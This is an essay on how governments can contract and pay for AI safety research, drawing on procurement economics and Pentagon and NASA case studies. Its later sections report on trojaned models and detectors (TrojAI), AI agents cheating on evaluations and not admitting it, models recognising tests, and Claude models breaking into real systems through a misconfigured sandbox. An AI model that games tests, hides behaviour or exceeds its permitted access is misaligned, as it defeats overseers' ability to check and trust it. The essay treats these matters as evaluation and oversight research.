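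In the model, the funder also benefits from making progress reports slightly burdensome for the researcher. Some paperwork can therefore be useful even when nobody learns anything from it. UK AISI's monthly grant reviews are harder to justify this way, because the funder in the model needs no reports before the soft deadline. Monthly reviews make more sense if officials can judge the research for themselves.

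In a model by Feng, Westerfield and colleagues, the sponsor responds to a late setback by choosing at random between cancelling the project and extending it. A sponsor that can't commit to choosing at random gives the contractor more time instead. A project can run far over schedule and still be cancelled even when the sponsor manages it as well as possible, so a large overrun is weak evidence that officials made a mistake.

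### A bad approach or a hard problem

When one approach fails, the funder has to decide whether to try another. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) studies a researcher who can keep inventing approaches but doesn't know how hard the problem is. The first approach may have failed because it was wrong, or because the problem is hard and even a good approach takes a long time.

A researcher who doesn't know how difficult a problem is should sometimes return to an earlier approach. If they knew the difficulty, they would work on each approach for a set time and never go back. When a second approach also fails, the problem looks harder, so the first approach looks less likely to have been wrong. In one of Wu's numerical examples, the researcher works on the first approach for 1.06 units of time and on the second for another 1.06, then spends 0.13 on both together before starting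 a third. A funder that permanently cancels a project after one failure can't return to its approach later, which is another reason to keep records of failed methods.

Wu also examined a funder that can't see which approaches the researcher is trying. The researcher bears the cost of inventing a new approach but gets only part of the reward, so they spend too long on old ones. The funder can offer a larger share for early success to encourage a broad search, but it may have to raise the share later as the problem starts to look hard. Together, these two effects can produce a contract that tolerates or even rewards early failure, as in Manso's model.

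Other projects make visible progress but suffer setbacks, and the funder has to decide whether to start again. *Optimal Project Management* (Bonatti, Cetemen and Toikka, 2026) gives the example of a company that abandons an AI model after poor early results and retrains it from scratch. When the funder can't see effort, the work goes more slowly, and the funder gives up sooner and chooses a less ambitious goal at the start. The funder may also restart too readily if a new attempt would begin close to the finish, because this replaces effort it would otherwise have to pay for, or wait too long if a new attempt would leave most of the work still to do.

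In Bonatti and colleagues' basic model, which has no restarts, the funder can get the best result with a series of short contracts, and neither side has to commit to the next one. In Manso's model, the funder has to commit at the start. This difference matters for staged safety research, but Bonatti and colleagues assume that everyone can see how much progress the team has made, which is more realistic for writing test software than for alignment research.

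### What would change the ranking

The results depend heavily on the tool's value. If it were worth £10m instead of £40m, the government would gain £2.9m from a staged contract with a good expert, but only £0.9m from two teams that both carried on to the end, even if their approaches were independent. The £14m prize would cost more than the tool was worth. Stopping hard projects would also matter less. If the expert stopped all the hard projects as well as the impossible ones, the government would still gain £1.7m, compared with £0.8m if nobody stopped anything.

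If the tool were more likely to be impossible, fixed prices would do better. Suppose the chances of easy and hard work are both halved, so that the chance that the tool is impossible rises to 65%. Bidders then need £7.29m to break even, which is enough to make them finish hard work. Price competition gives the government £11.4m, as much as it would get with a perfect expert, while reimbursement with nobody to stop the work gives it £6.9m. But the supplier would lose £1m nearly two-thirds of the time.

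Fixed prices do much worse if the government can't check whether the tool works. Suppose a supplier that has finished the first phase can spend £1m on a fake that passes the government's tests. At a price of £7m, it will fake the tool whenever the work is hard or impossible. The government then pays £7m every time but gets a working tool only 30% of the time, so its average gain falls from £23.1m to £5m. The prize has the same weakness. If the government covers the supplier's costs whether or not the work succeeds, the supplier has less reason to fake a result, though it may still want to impress the government and win the next contract.

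All these calculations also assume that the government knows the odds. *Robust Contracts with Exploration* (2022) studies a funder that doesn't know what its researchers can do and wants the best result it can guarantee. The contract that achieves this pays the researcher a fixed share of the value they produce, even when the funder can learn from earlier researchers and adjust later contracts. The government wouldn't have to calculate a deadline from numbers that nobody has, but it would have to put a price on each result. It could do that for a tool that saves a known amount of testing time, but not for a proof that might make future models safer.

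## Who should pay when the work proves harder than expected

In the invented example, the supplier that won with a £4.33m bid walked away when the work proved hard. Defence contractors usually carry on instead, late and over budget, and argue with the government about who should pay. The Pentagon and NASA have tried both fixed prices and cost reimbursement on very uncertain work, and their records show what happens under each when a project goes wrong.

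### Low bids and expensive changes

Economists began measuring overruns in the early 1960s. Peck and Scherer (1962), in *The Weapons Acquisition Process*, studied twelve American weapons programmes and seven commercial products. On average, the weapons cost 3.2 times their original estimates to develop and took about a third longer than estimated. The later a programme ran, the further it tended to go over budget. Williamson, reviewing this book and Scherer's 1964 sequel, cites a correlation of 0.57, so delays statistically account for about a third of the variation in cost overruns.

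Bad luck alone is unlikely to explain an average that high. A company competing for a new missile had good reason to quote an optimistic price, since losing could leave its engineers without work for years. The military service that wanted the missile had good reason to believe the quote, because Congress might refuse to fund an expensive one. Once the government had chosen a winner, no other company could easily take over, so the winner could charge a lot for any later change. Defence officials call this kind of bidding "buying in".

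Suppose a job will cost £10m as specified, and every bidder expects the government to ask for changes later. The changes will cost £2m to make, but the winner will be able to charge £5m for them. Competition then pushes the bids down to £7m. The government pays £12m in total, which is what the work cost, but its accounts show an overrun of 71%, and it approved the project on the basis of a false price. It may also have picked the company that was best at charging for changes, when another would have done better work.

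*Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, 2004) found that buyers often change highway contracts after awarding them to the lowest bidder, and that the expected cost of agreeing these changes significantly affects bids. In the version published in 2014, this cost made up 7.5% to 14% of the winning bid. A road resurfacing job is far easier to specify than a study of how an AI model deceives people.

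Tight budgets seem to encourage low estimates. The Department of Defense's *Performance of the Defense Acquisition System* (2015), an annual report on how well the Pentagon buys weapons, cites research by the Institute for Defense Analyses showing that unit costs grew by about 30% in programmes that began when money was short, and by about 10% in others. McNicol, a researcher at the same institute, found that changes to the Pentagon's buying process in 1969 reduced the average growth in unit cost. Part of an overrun therefore seems to depend on how officials approve a project, before anyone has chosen the type of contract.

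One result doesn't fit the theory of buying in. The Department of Defense's *Performance of the Defense Acquisition System* (2014) reports that the median price of development contracts rose by 11% when at least two companies had bid, but by 48% when the Pentagon bought a new system from a single bidder. If competitors routinely bid low and recovered the money through changes, prices should have grown more with competition. Perhaps competition also makes companies estimate their costs more carefully, or put better staff on the job.

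### Why a fixed price makes changes harder

Bajari and Tadelis (2001), in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, explain why a buyer might choose to reimburse costs even though this gives the supplier less reason to save money. They based their model on private construction. It works as follows:

1. The buyer decides how detailed a design to write. More detail costs more, especially for a complex project.
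2. The buyer offers either a fixed price or cost reimbursement.
3. The supplier decides how hard to try to save money.
4. The work shows whether the design was right. If it wasn't, the two sides have to agree on a change.

Under a fixed-price contract, the supplier tries hard to save money, but every change to the work needs a new price. The supplier knows what the change will cost and the buyer doesn't, so they may argue over the price for months. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the supplier can do the new work and send the bill.

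Suppose a government wants software for testing AI agents. A fixed price would lead the supplier to save £0.6m, but agreeing a change would cost the two sides £2m more than under cost reimbursement. The fixed price is better only if the chance of needing a change is below 30%. The government can reduce that chance by paying for a more detailed design.

| Project | Cost of design | Chance of a change | Average cost of agreeing it | Net gain from a fixed price |
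|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, detailed design | £0.1m | 10% | £0.2m | £0.3m |
| Complex, detailed design | £0.8m | 10% | £0.2m | −£0.4m |
| Complex, rough design | £0 | 60% | £1.2m | −£0.6m |

The last column compares each case with reimbursing the supplier's costs under a rough design. A fixed price works for the simple project because the government can describe it cheaply. For the complex project, both a detailed design and later changes cost more than the supplier would save.

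*Incentive versus Transaction Costs*, an earlier version of the paper, also works out when a buyer should prefer one of these simple contracts to an incentive contract that shares the overrun. The result may explain why buyers use the simple ones so often.

In *Auctions versus Negotiations in Procurement*, Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis examined private building contracts in Northern California from 1995 to 2000 and concluded that competitive auctions may perform poorly when a project is complex, the design is incomplete and few firms can bid. An auction can also prevent the buyer from asking a builder for advice on the design. An AI safety institute has the same problem if it publishes a fixed specification before talking to the laboratories that know which experiments are possible.

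A weakness of the theory is that when changes are easy to agree, a buyer may ask for too many, and a supplier that recovers all its costs has little reason to object. A project under cost reimbursement can therefore become very expensive even if it avoids expensive arguments.

### Fixed prices that went wrong

Five American aerospace projects show how differently the losses can fall.

| Project | Original price | Supplier's loss | What happened to the government |
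|---|---|---|---|
| C-5A transport aircraft | About $1.9bn | $200m | Paid the rest of the overrun and got fewer aircraft |
| A-12 attack aircraft | Up to $4.8bn | $400m settlement, plus its own spending | Paid about $2.7bn and got no aircraft |
| KC-46 tanker | $4.9bn | $7bn to $9.6bn | Got aircraft late, with technical problems |
| New Air Force One | $3.9bn | Over $3bn | Still waiting, years behind schedule |
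| Starliner crew capsule | $4.2bn | Over $2bn | Made extra payments and can't yet use it for regular crew flights |

The fixed price in Lockheed's 1965 contract for the C-5A aircraft stopped protecting taxpayers once the loss was large enough to bankrupt the company. Under a policy called "total package procurement", Lockheed had to commit to prices for both development and production before it had finished designing the aircraft. By 1971 the losses threatened to ruin the company. The Pentagon still needed the aircraft, so it switched to reimbursing Lockheed's costs, limited the company's loss to $200m and accepted 81 aircraft instead of 115.

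The Navy refused a similar rescue for the A-12, a stealth aircraft that McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics began developing under a fixed-price incentive contract in 1988. The Pentagon cancelled it in January 1991, when it was overweight and far behind schedule. The two sides then spent 23 years in court over who owed what. In 2014 General Dynamics and Boeing, which had bought McDonnell Douglas, agreed to provide $400m in aircraft and services. Frank Kendall, then head of acquisition at the Pentagon, called the A-12 one of its "disastrous outliers", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

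On the KC-46, the fixed price did make the supplier pay, because Boeing has to cover all costs above the $4.9bn ceiling. It had recorded losses of about $1.7bn by 2016, according to the Department of Defense's *Performance of the Defense Acquisition System* (2016). Later estimates put the total at more than $7bn (Breaking Defense, 2026), more than $8bn (Defense News, *Boeing reports $565M loss on KC-46 as firm looks forward to repricing*, 2026) and $9.55bn (Everstine, *Boeing Reports New KC-46 Charge*). All three are well above the original price of the contract.

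Boeing may recover some of this money. The Air Force has decided to buy up to 75 more tankers without competition, and the two sides planned to start negotiating the price in autumn 2026. Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, told investors that this had been "a bad contract for the last decade" and that the new order gave the company a chance to set a new price. If Boeing charges more for the next tankers because it lost money on the first ones, taxpayers will pay part of the old overrun. A careful buyer would base the new price on what those tankers will cost to build.

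The KC-46 was one of several such contracts. Defense One's *Boeing's defense unit to eat $1.7 billion in fourth quarter* (2025) lists five programmes that contributed to Boeing's losses in the last three months of 2024, including Starliner, a training jet and a refuelling drone. Boeing (2026) reported that its defence division lost $5.4bn in 2024 and $128m in 2025. The division made a profit in the first half of 2026, despite another $280m charge on the new Air Force One (Boeing's second-quarter results). That charge brought the total loss on the two presidential aircraft to more than $3bn, according to the Washington Examiner's *Boeing reaches $3 billion in losses while building new Air Force One*.

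### Starliner and its rival

In 2014 NASA gave fixed-price contracts to Boeing and SpaceX to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. SpaceX, which had already built a cargo capsule under the COTS programme, got $2.6bn, and Boeing got $4.2bn. SpaceX began flying crews in 2020. Boeing's first crewed test, in June 2024, was supposed to last about ten days. After helium leaks and propulsion failures, NASA decided the capsule wasn't safe enough to bring its two astronauts home, and they returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

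NASA still paid more than the fixed price. In 2019, its inspector general questioned $187m of extra payments to Boeing, made to speed up the work. By June 2026, Boeing's and SpaceX's contracts had grown from a total of $6.8bn to more than $8bn, according to the inspector general's announcement of a new audit, though NASA also ordered more flights from SpaceX during that time.

NASA also cut Boeing's firm order from six missions to four, made the other two optional, and decided that the next flight would carry only cargo (NASA, 2025). *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope* reports that the June 2026 audit found Boeing still hadn't fixed the leaks and propulsion failures. Behind the Black's *NASA's IG* quotes the audit's advice to delay payments for a later mission until NASA has certified the capsule for astronauts. Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's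 space capsule* (2026) reports that no astronauts will fly in the capsule until 2028.

Both companies had fixed-price contracts for the same task, so the type of contract can't explain why only one succeeded, but it may have affected how NASA supervised them. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* reports that NASA's own investigation found problems with contract management and oversight dating from the start of the programme. A buyer that expects the supplier to bear all the risk can easily neglect technical problems, but here the supplier bore only the financial risk, and NASA's astronauts bore the physical risk.

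Fixed prices have held better on NASA's lunar landers. New Space Economy reports that, by March 2026, SpaceX's contract had grown by 6% and Blue Origin's by less than 1%. But these figures cover only what NASA has agreed to pay, not the companies' own spending, so the KC-46 could look like a success by the same measure.

### Cost reimbursement has failed too

The Sentinel nuclear missile will replace one that entered service in 1970. In 2016 the Pentagon warned that its cost was very uncertain because the United States hadn't developed such a missile for so long. In 2020 the Air Force gave Northrop Grumman, the only bidder, a $13.3bn cost-reimbursement contract to develop it. By July 2024 the Pentagon expected the whole programme to cost $141bn, 81% more than it had estimated in 2020.

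That estimate includes production and construction, so the development contract accounts for only part of the increase. Much of the rest came from the silos and launch centres, which needed more work than the Air Force had expected. US law requires the Pentagon to cancel a programme when costs rise this much, unless it certifies that the programme is essential. The Pentagon certified Sentinel and carried on. Taxpayers will pay for almost all of the increase, whereas Boeing's shareholders paid for most of the KC-46's.

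Mature technology can also become expensive. NASA's Space Launch System, its rocket for sending astronauts towards the Moon, uses engines and boosters based on those of the Space Shuttle. In 2023 NASA's inspector general reported that four contracts for them had grown from about $7bn to at least $13.1bn, and criticised NASA for reimbursing costs on some work that was predictable enough for a fixed price.

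### Which contracts overrun more?

People remember these famous failures because they went badly, so we can't use them to judge which type of contract works better. The Pentagon's 2014 report covers many more projects, with data on 166 major contracts, most of them from after 2000. Median costs fell by 2% under fixed-price contracts and rose by 17% under other contracts, which were mostly cost-reimbursement. With larger contracts given more weight, costs rose by 14% and 33%, respectively.

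But officials use fixed prices mainly for safer work. Fixed-price contracts accounted for 10% of spending on development and 73% of spending on production, when the design is largely settled. Costs grew by an average of 41% in development and 11% in production, again weighted by contract size.

The simple comparison is misleading because the choice of projects could explain nearly the whole gap. By a rough calculation, if contract type made no difference to costs and the Pentagon spent equal amounts on development and production, fixed-price contracts would still show average cost growth of about 15%, because most of them are for production. Other contracts would show about 34%. Both figures almost exactly match what the Pentagon found. This isn't proof, because medians don't combine as neatly as averages.

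The Department of Defense's *Performance of the Defense Acquisition System* (2013) compared 433 development contracts from 1970 to 2011, of which 355 reimbursed costs and 78 had fixed prices. After adjusting for the amount of work added, whether the product was an aircraft, and whether work began before the two sides agreed on final terms, it found no significant difference in cost growth between the two types. It found no significant difference in delays either.

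The adjustment for added work may hide part of the effect of contract type. Bajari and Tadelis argue that the main difference between the contracts is how easily the two sides can change the work. A study that compares only contracts with the same amount of added work can't measure the effect of that difference. In the 2013 report, 53 of 176 large development contracts seem to have had major work added later, and only 50 had little cost growth of any kind. Total cost growth was 61 percentage points lower when the work stayed stable in the first year.

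The 2014 report took a different approach and compared development contracts only with each other.

| Type of development contract | Number | Median cost growth |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly cost reimbursement without a cost-sharing formula | 44 | 27% |
| Firm fixed price | 6 | 39% |
| Incentive contract with a formula for sharing costs | 33 | 14% |

The report concluded that a clear formula for sharing savings and overruns mattered more than whether officials called the contract "fixed-price" or "cost-plus". Suppliers with such a formula earned slightly less profit than those in the first group, so paying them more doesn't explain the better cost control. This is evidence against the theory that a buyer should usually choose one of those two extremes.

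Projects at the same stage still differ in other ways. US rules reserve award fees for work where officials can't set useful targets in advance, and the first group includes award-fee contracts. The incentive contracts may therefore have covered better-defined projects. Six firm-fixed-price contracts are also too few to show much. The report's finding is useful evidence for sharing costs, but the real effect may be smaller than 13 percentage points.

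The Pentagon later used more incentive contracts, and average annual cost growth on its major contracts fell from 9% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, according to the 2016 report. The Pentagon had also made other reforms, such as telling managers to set cost targets below their budgets, so it's hard to know how much the incentive contracts contributed.

### What carries over to safety research

The 2016 report advises against fixed prices in development unless a project generally meets five conditions: the requirements are stable, the technology is mature, the supplier is experienced, the supplier can absorb an overrun, and it has a business reason to do so. A project to adapt an existing virology test could meet the first three. A project to build a deception detector would fail most of them, and a small nonprofit would probably fail the last two whatever the project.

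Boeing could absorb losses larger than the original price of the KC-46 contract because its defence division alone had revenue of $27bn in 2025. Suppose a nonprofit with £1m in reserves agrees to do a project for £2m. If the work costs £3m, it uses up all its reserves. A donor might rescue it, but that money could have paid for other safety research. The overrun can therefore reduce the total amount of research even when the government pays nothing extra.

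Defence companies also have more ways to recover a loss. In the 2014 report, the median profit margin was 7% on development and 13% on production. A company can accept a poor deal on development if it expects to sell the aircraft for 20 years. Most alignment research has no production stage, so a laboratory that loses money on the first contract may never recover the money. The laboratory also has less reason to bid unrealistically low, unless it expects repeat orders.

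Safety research is more like professional services than like building aircraft. Harmon and Arnold (2013), in *Choice of Contract Type and Other Policy Initiatives for Reducing Contract Prices*, found that services are harder to specify and measure, and may offer fewer ways to cut costs because most of the money pays for people's time. Large service companies had agreed to lower fees than makers of military equipment but ended up with similar profit margins. One possible explanation is that the government couldn't tell how much work a fixed price should buy. Harmon and Arnold suggest more fixed-price incentive contracts, which would give the government a share of the savings.

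Other differences make cost reimbursement safer for research than for weapons. A research project stopped halfway may still leave the government with test software and a record of which methods failed, while a half-built aircraft may be useless. Most research spending is on salaries and computing, which a team can reduce within months. The buyer can also supply the computing separately, as AI Forge does.

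The greater danger is an overrun that never appears in the accounts. Suppose a government pays £800,000 for safety tests on eight AI models, and each test turns out to need £160,000 of work instead of £100,000. Under cost reimbursement with a fixed ceiling, the team might test five models thoroughly and then run out of money. Under a fixed price for eight reports, it might test all eight but spend too little time on each. Either way, the government pays £800,000 and records no overrun. The shortfall is easier to notice in the first case because three reports are missing.

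A buyer therefore needs to record how much work it expected as well as how much it paid. It could compare the planned and actual hours for the five completed tests and see that they took 60% more work than expected. It could then add money, accept fewer tests or change the method. If it had bought eight reports at a fixed price, it would probably have no right to see the hours.

An incentive contract can let the supplier share an overrun without ruining it. Suppose the £2m project has a target fee of £100,000, and the government pays 90% of any cost above the target. If the work costs £3m, the government pays £3m in total, and the nonprofit loses its fee but keeps its reserves. The nonprofit has little incentive to save money because it keeps only 10p of each pound it saves, so the government should also set a ceiling of, say, £2.5m. When spending approaches the ceiling, the two sides have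 to decide whether the research is worth continuing.

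## Whether a buyer can tell that safety research has succeeded

An agreement to share cost overruns settles who pays for extra work, but the government still has to decide whether the work was good. Fixed-price contracts and prizes reward results, so they work only if someone can check those results. When the check covers only part of what the government wants, a bigger reward for passing it can make the research worse.

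### Paying for what the buyer can count

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, sought to explain why employers often pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and workers respond strongly to bonuses. They argued that most jobs consist of several tasks, and that a bonus for one takes effort away from the others.

Suppose a firm tests an AI model for a government. It runs standard test questions, which the government can count, and searches for unexpected dangerous behaviour, which the government can't measure. The firm is willing to work ten weeks for a fixed fee and doesn't mind how it divides them between the two tasks. To the government, each of the first six weeks of standard tests is worth £20,000, and each week after that is worth £5,000. Each of the first four weeks of searching is worth £30,000, and further weeks are worth nothing.

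Under the fixed fee, the government asks for six weeks of tests and four weeks of searching, and gets work worth £240,000. If it adds a bonus of £6,000 for each week's worth of tests, the firm abandons the search. The firm also keeps working until the 12-week deadline, because the bonus is more than the £5,000 that each extra week costs it. The government pays £72,000 in bonuses on top of the fee and gets tests worth £150,000, which is £90,000 less than the work it got under the fixed fee alone.

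A bonus of £1 would have ended the search, because this firm has no preference between the tasks. But most safety researchers care about finding problems. If the firm values a useful week of searching £3,000 more than a week of tests, a bonus below £3,000 won't end the search.

In practice a bonus usually shifts some of the effort, not all of it. For that case, if we ignore risk, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula reduces to

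best bonus = B₁ − k × B₂

where B₁ is the value to the buyer of one more hour on the measured task, B₂ is the value of one more hour on the unmeasured task, and k is the number of unmeasured hours that each extra measured hour displaces. If an hour of tests is worth £100, an hour of searching is worth £150 and k is 0.4, the best bonus is £40 an hour. If an hour of searching is worth £250, the best bonus is zero. When the measure is unreliable and the supplier dislikes risk, the bonus should be closer to zero still.

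Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and the rest to another. A government could buy standard tests from one firm at a fixed price and pay another firm for the time it spends searching. But the people who run the standard tests are often the first to notice something odd, and this arrangement gives them no reason to follow it up.

### Measuring explanations

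Three American research programmes have already had to measure this kind of work. They began before today's AI agents existed, so their scores are out of date, but governments still face the same measurement problems.

DARPA's explainable AI programme, which ran in the late 2010s, aimed to build systems whose decisions people could understand and "appropriately trust" (Gunning and Aha, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*). Some teams explained an AI system's recommendations to an analyst, and others explained an autonomous system's actions to its operator. The teams had to test people as well as software. In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, DARPA's Turek counts 12,700 participants in their studies. Researchers supervised 1,900 of them, and the rest worked through the experiments alone, for example online.

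Participants preferred AI systems that explained their decisions. But explanations improved their performance only on tasks hard enough for the help to matter, and the effort of understanding an explanation could hinder them. Explanations helped most when the AI was wrong. Turek also warns that measures can change over time, so a tool that passes a user study might not pass it a month later.

Several results were good by one measure and less impressive by another. In a study of chest images, radiologists saw examples chosen to explain an algorithm that diagnosed collapsed lungs. They were better at predicting the algorithm's diagnosis than at identifying a collapsed lung. A buyer who wanted explanations would call this a success, but a hospital mainly wants correct diagnoses. One technique raised accuracy at identifying birds from 82.3% to 85%. That gain is easy to verify, but users may not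 have understood the system any better.

The teams also had to design tasks that gave explanations a chance to help. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a study in which people played a small version of the video game StarCraft II alone, then with an AI helper, then with explanations of what the helper was doing. The researchers needed a game hard enough for people to want help, and an AI that was good at some parts and bad at others. These choices made the experiment more informative, but a result from such a carefully balanced game may not carry over to a military analyst's job. In *Reframing Explanation as an Interactive Medium*, another team found that fixed explanations gave limited help, for example in teaching people to identify birds, and switched to explanations that users could explore.

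More recent work suggests that user satisfaction is an especially poor basis for payment. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) used a chess tutor to show that most explanations, correct or not, make users more satisfied. Language models can now produce fluent explanations of almost anything. DARPA warns in its AI Forge agenda that automated explanations may be unfaithful to the model and lead people to trust it too much.

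### Measuring robustness

DARPA launched Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) in 2019. The programme dealt with inputs designed to fool an AI system, such as an altered stop sign that a self-driving car reads as a 45 mph speed limit. DARPA complained at the launch that researchers had designed existing defences for specific, known attacks.

DARPA's call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD)*, asked for defences and better ways to evaluate them. It left the form of payment open, allowing procurement contracts, grants, cooperative agreements and other transactions. This was sensible because DARPA couldn't have paid by results until someone had built a good test.

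One product was Armory, a public platform on which researchers can run the same attacks against different defences and vary the conditions. In 2024 DARPA handed new defensive tools from the programme to the Pentagon's main AI office, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). A handover is better evidence of usefulness than a score, because another office was willing to take the tools, but it doesn't show that military systems became harder to fool.

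Attackers can also change their methods once they know the defence. Google's paper *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that many academic tests still use attacks that don't adapt, which can make a defence look safer than it is. A contract that pays for blocking 95% of a fixed list of attacks therefore buys protection against those attacks. In 2026, seven years after GARD began, DARPA still wanted AI Forge researchers to work out, among other problems, how to measure robustness credibly.

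### TrojAI's hidden tests

IARPA gave its TrojAI programme a more precise goal. A trojan is a hidden behaviour that someone has put into an AI model and that appears only in response to a particular trigger. For example, an image classifier might work normally until it sees a certain sticker. The programme started work in 2020 and paid several research teams to build software that could tell which models contained trojans. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe how the testing worked:

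1. A separate test team, led by NIST, trained a set of models and planted trojans in about half of them.
2. The test team released some of the models for practice and kept the others secret.
3. Each research team submitted its detector as a self-contained program.
4. NIST ran the program on the secret models, without an internet connection or any help from its creators, and published the score.
5. The test team started another round with a different kind of model or trojan.

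IARPA could have sent the secret models to the researchers and asked for their answers, but people might then have found the trojans by hand, and IARPA wanted software that worked without human help. The stricter method meant that the teams had to spend time making their programs reliable, because research software often needs its creators to watch over it.

The tests were also a large project. NIST and its partners produced 19,264 models for 27 sets of tests, and had another 28,235 left over that missed the accuracy standard or weren't needed. The sets shrank as AI models grew. The first round, on image classifiers in 2020, had 1,000 practice models and 100 in the main test. A round on language models in April 2024 had 12 of each.

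Small tests make payment by results unreliable. If a detector classifies 11 of 12 models correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy is about 62% to nearly 100%. If it classifies 92 of 100 correctly, the interval is about 85% to 96%. If a supplier had to reach 90% accuracy to get paid, payment would depend heavily on luck in the smaller test.

IARPA also changed its measures during the programme. The original score penalised detectors that assigned the wrong probabilities, even if they were good at telling models with trojans from clean ones. The test team added a measure of how often a detector gives a model with a trojan a higher score than a clean one, where 0.5 is as good as guessing and 1 is perfect. Under a fixed-price contract tied to the original score, both sides would have had to renegotiate to make this change.

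In the April 2024 round, the four best detectors all scored a perfect 1. The official test included only trojans that worked more than 95% of the time, so the test team then tried the detectors on 12 models with less reliable trojans. The results varied widely, and the worst was about as good as guessing. But in a similar comparison in an earlier round, which used models that answer questions, scores typically fell by less than 0.05. The government therefore couldn't tell from a perfect score whether a detector would work on slightly different models without running another test.

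Other results suggest that passing a round was weak evidence of wider usefulness. Detectors often fitted the practice models too closely, and many were very sensitive to small changes in how a model had been trained. A method that worked on images needed a lot of work before it could handle language. Combining detectors from several research teams worked better than combining several from one team, which adds to the case for funding different approaches.

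Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet be sure of removing a trojan completely, and that large language models have made traditional detection methods obsolete. Reese managed the programme and many of the co-authors took part in it, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate its failures. The largest models tested had nine billion parameters, and the programme ended before it could study AI agents or newer models that reason at length. Its public collection of models is still useful for research, but a government shouldn't treat a high TrojAI score as evidence that a detector works on the best models of 2026.

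### Evaluations that arrive on time and mislead

Safety evaluations are the easiest of the three kinds of safety work to specify, but a supplier can meet the contract exactly and still give the government the wrong answer. One reason is that AI agents sometimes cheat on tests. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman used an AI tool to search records of the US centre's past tests for cheating. They counted an agent as cheating if it exploited a gap between what a task was meant to measure and how the test measured it, for example by finding the answer online or using a flaw in the automatic marking.

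| Test | Skill | Runs that succeeded by cheating, at minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Hacking challenges | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 0.1% by finding answers, 0.2% by exploiting the marking |
| CVE-Bench, internal version | Exploiting known security flaws | 4.8% |

Even these low rates can distort a result. If a model appeared to solve 10% of the tasks in the last test, but 4.8 percentage points of that came from cheating, its real score would be about half the reported score. Cheating also makes comparisons unfair, because a model that follows the spirit of the instructions gets a lower score than one that doesn't.

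Cheating on tests may become a bigger problem as models improve. NIST describes an experiment in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic changed common tests so that models could pass only by cheating. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. In July 2026 CyberScoop reported that every model UK AISI checked for cheating in its hacking tests had tried to cheat, and that the models did not reliably admit it when asked.

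A buyer can ask for the full records of a test as well as the final report, but reading a small sample of them is likely to miss rare cheating. If an agent cheats in 0.3% of runs, a random sample of 100 records has only a 26% chance of including a case. The buyer would need to read about 1,000 to have a 95% chance. NIST therefore suggests using AI tools to help search the records, though these can also miss cases.

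Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how long a faulty test can go unnoticed. An outside partner had built cybersecurity tests in which Claude models were supposed to have no internet access. A configuration error gave them access, and in four incidents they broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic found three of these by searching about 141,000 records, but the search missed some of the relevant tests. In August it found the fourth, which had happened in January. It then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

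If a government had bought those tests, it would probably have accepted and paid for them months before anyone discovered the fault. It could hold back part of the price for six months, or require the supplier to repeat a faulty test for free. It should also pay someone to check the test environment before the first run, because a correct report of what happened in a faulty environment is still misleading.

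Even a test with no cheating or technical faults may not show the buyer whether the research succeeded. DARPA argues that results from today's fixed tests do not credibly predict how AI agents perform in real use, partly because capable agents can learn that they are in a test. It wants researchers to develop tests that change over time and deliberately disrupt the agent's work. Such tests would be more realistic, but harder to describe and price in a contract.

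### Planted faults and natural ones

The buyer of an interpretability tool usually doesn't know the right answer in advance, so testers plant faults for the tool to find, as they did in TrojAI. But models also develop faults without anyone planting them. Reese and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that always associates cows with grass because its training pictures showed them together. Someone could exploit this shortcut in the same way as a planted trojan. TrojAI's detectors often flagged clean models because of such weaknesses, or because a model made a lot of mistakes. The test team responded by planting trojans in models that were as accurate and hard to fool as possible. This made the scores easier to interpret, but the models a government buys may be less accurate and easier to fool.

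A detector's usefulness also depends on what share of models have trojans. If a detector catches 95% of trojans and wrongly flags 5% of clean models, 95% of its warnings are correct when half the models have trojans, as in TrojAI. When only one model in 100 has a trojan, just 16% of the same detector's warnings are correct, so the government would need to investigate about six warnings for each trojan it found.

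A better test would measure what someone can do with the tool. Turek reports that in 2020 a person using an explanation tool was better at identifying sabotaged image classifiers than the automated systems of the time. A government could give two groups of auditors the same models, let only one group use the tool, and compare what they find. Some of the models should have faults that earlier auditors found in ordinary use, because these resemble the faults the government is worried about. There may be few such cases, and a team that has read about them may have designed its tool to find them.

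The buyer could also ask the researchers to use their explanation to predict how the model will behave in situations they haven't seen. A correct prediction is stronger evidence than a convincing account of past behavior. But it supports the explanation only for that model and similar situations, so the buyer should pay for a result about a named model.

### Alignment research without an agreed test

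For much alignment research, experts don't agree on a test of success. The closest thing to an inspection so far is an expert review of a company's own argument that its models are safe. In August 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely. Three researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed that argument in October.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

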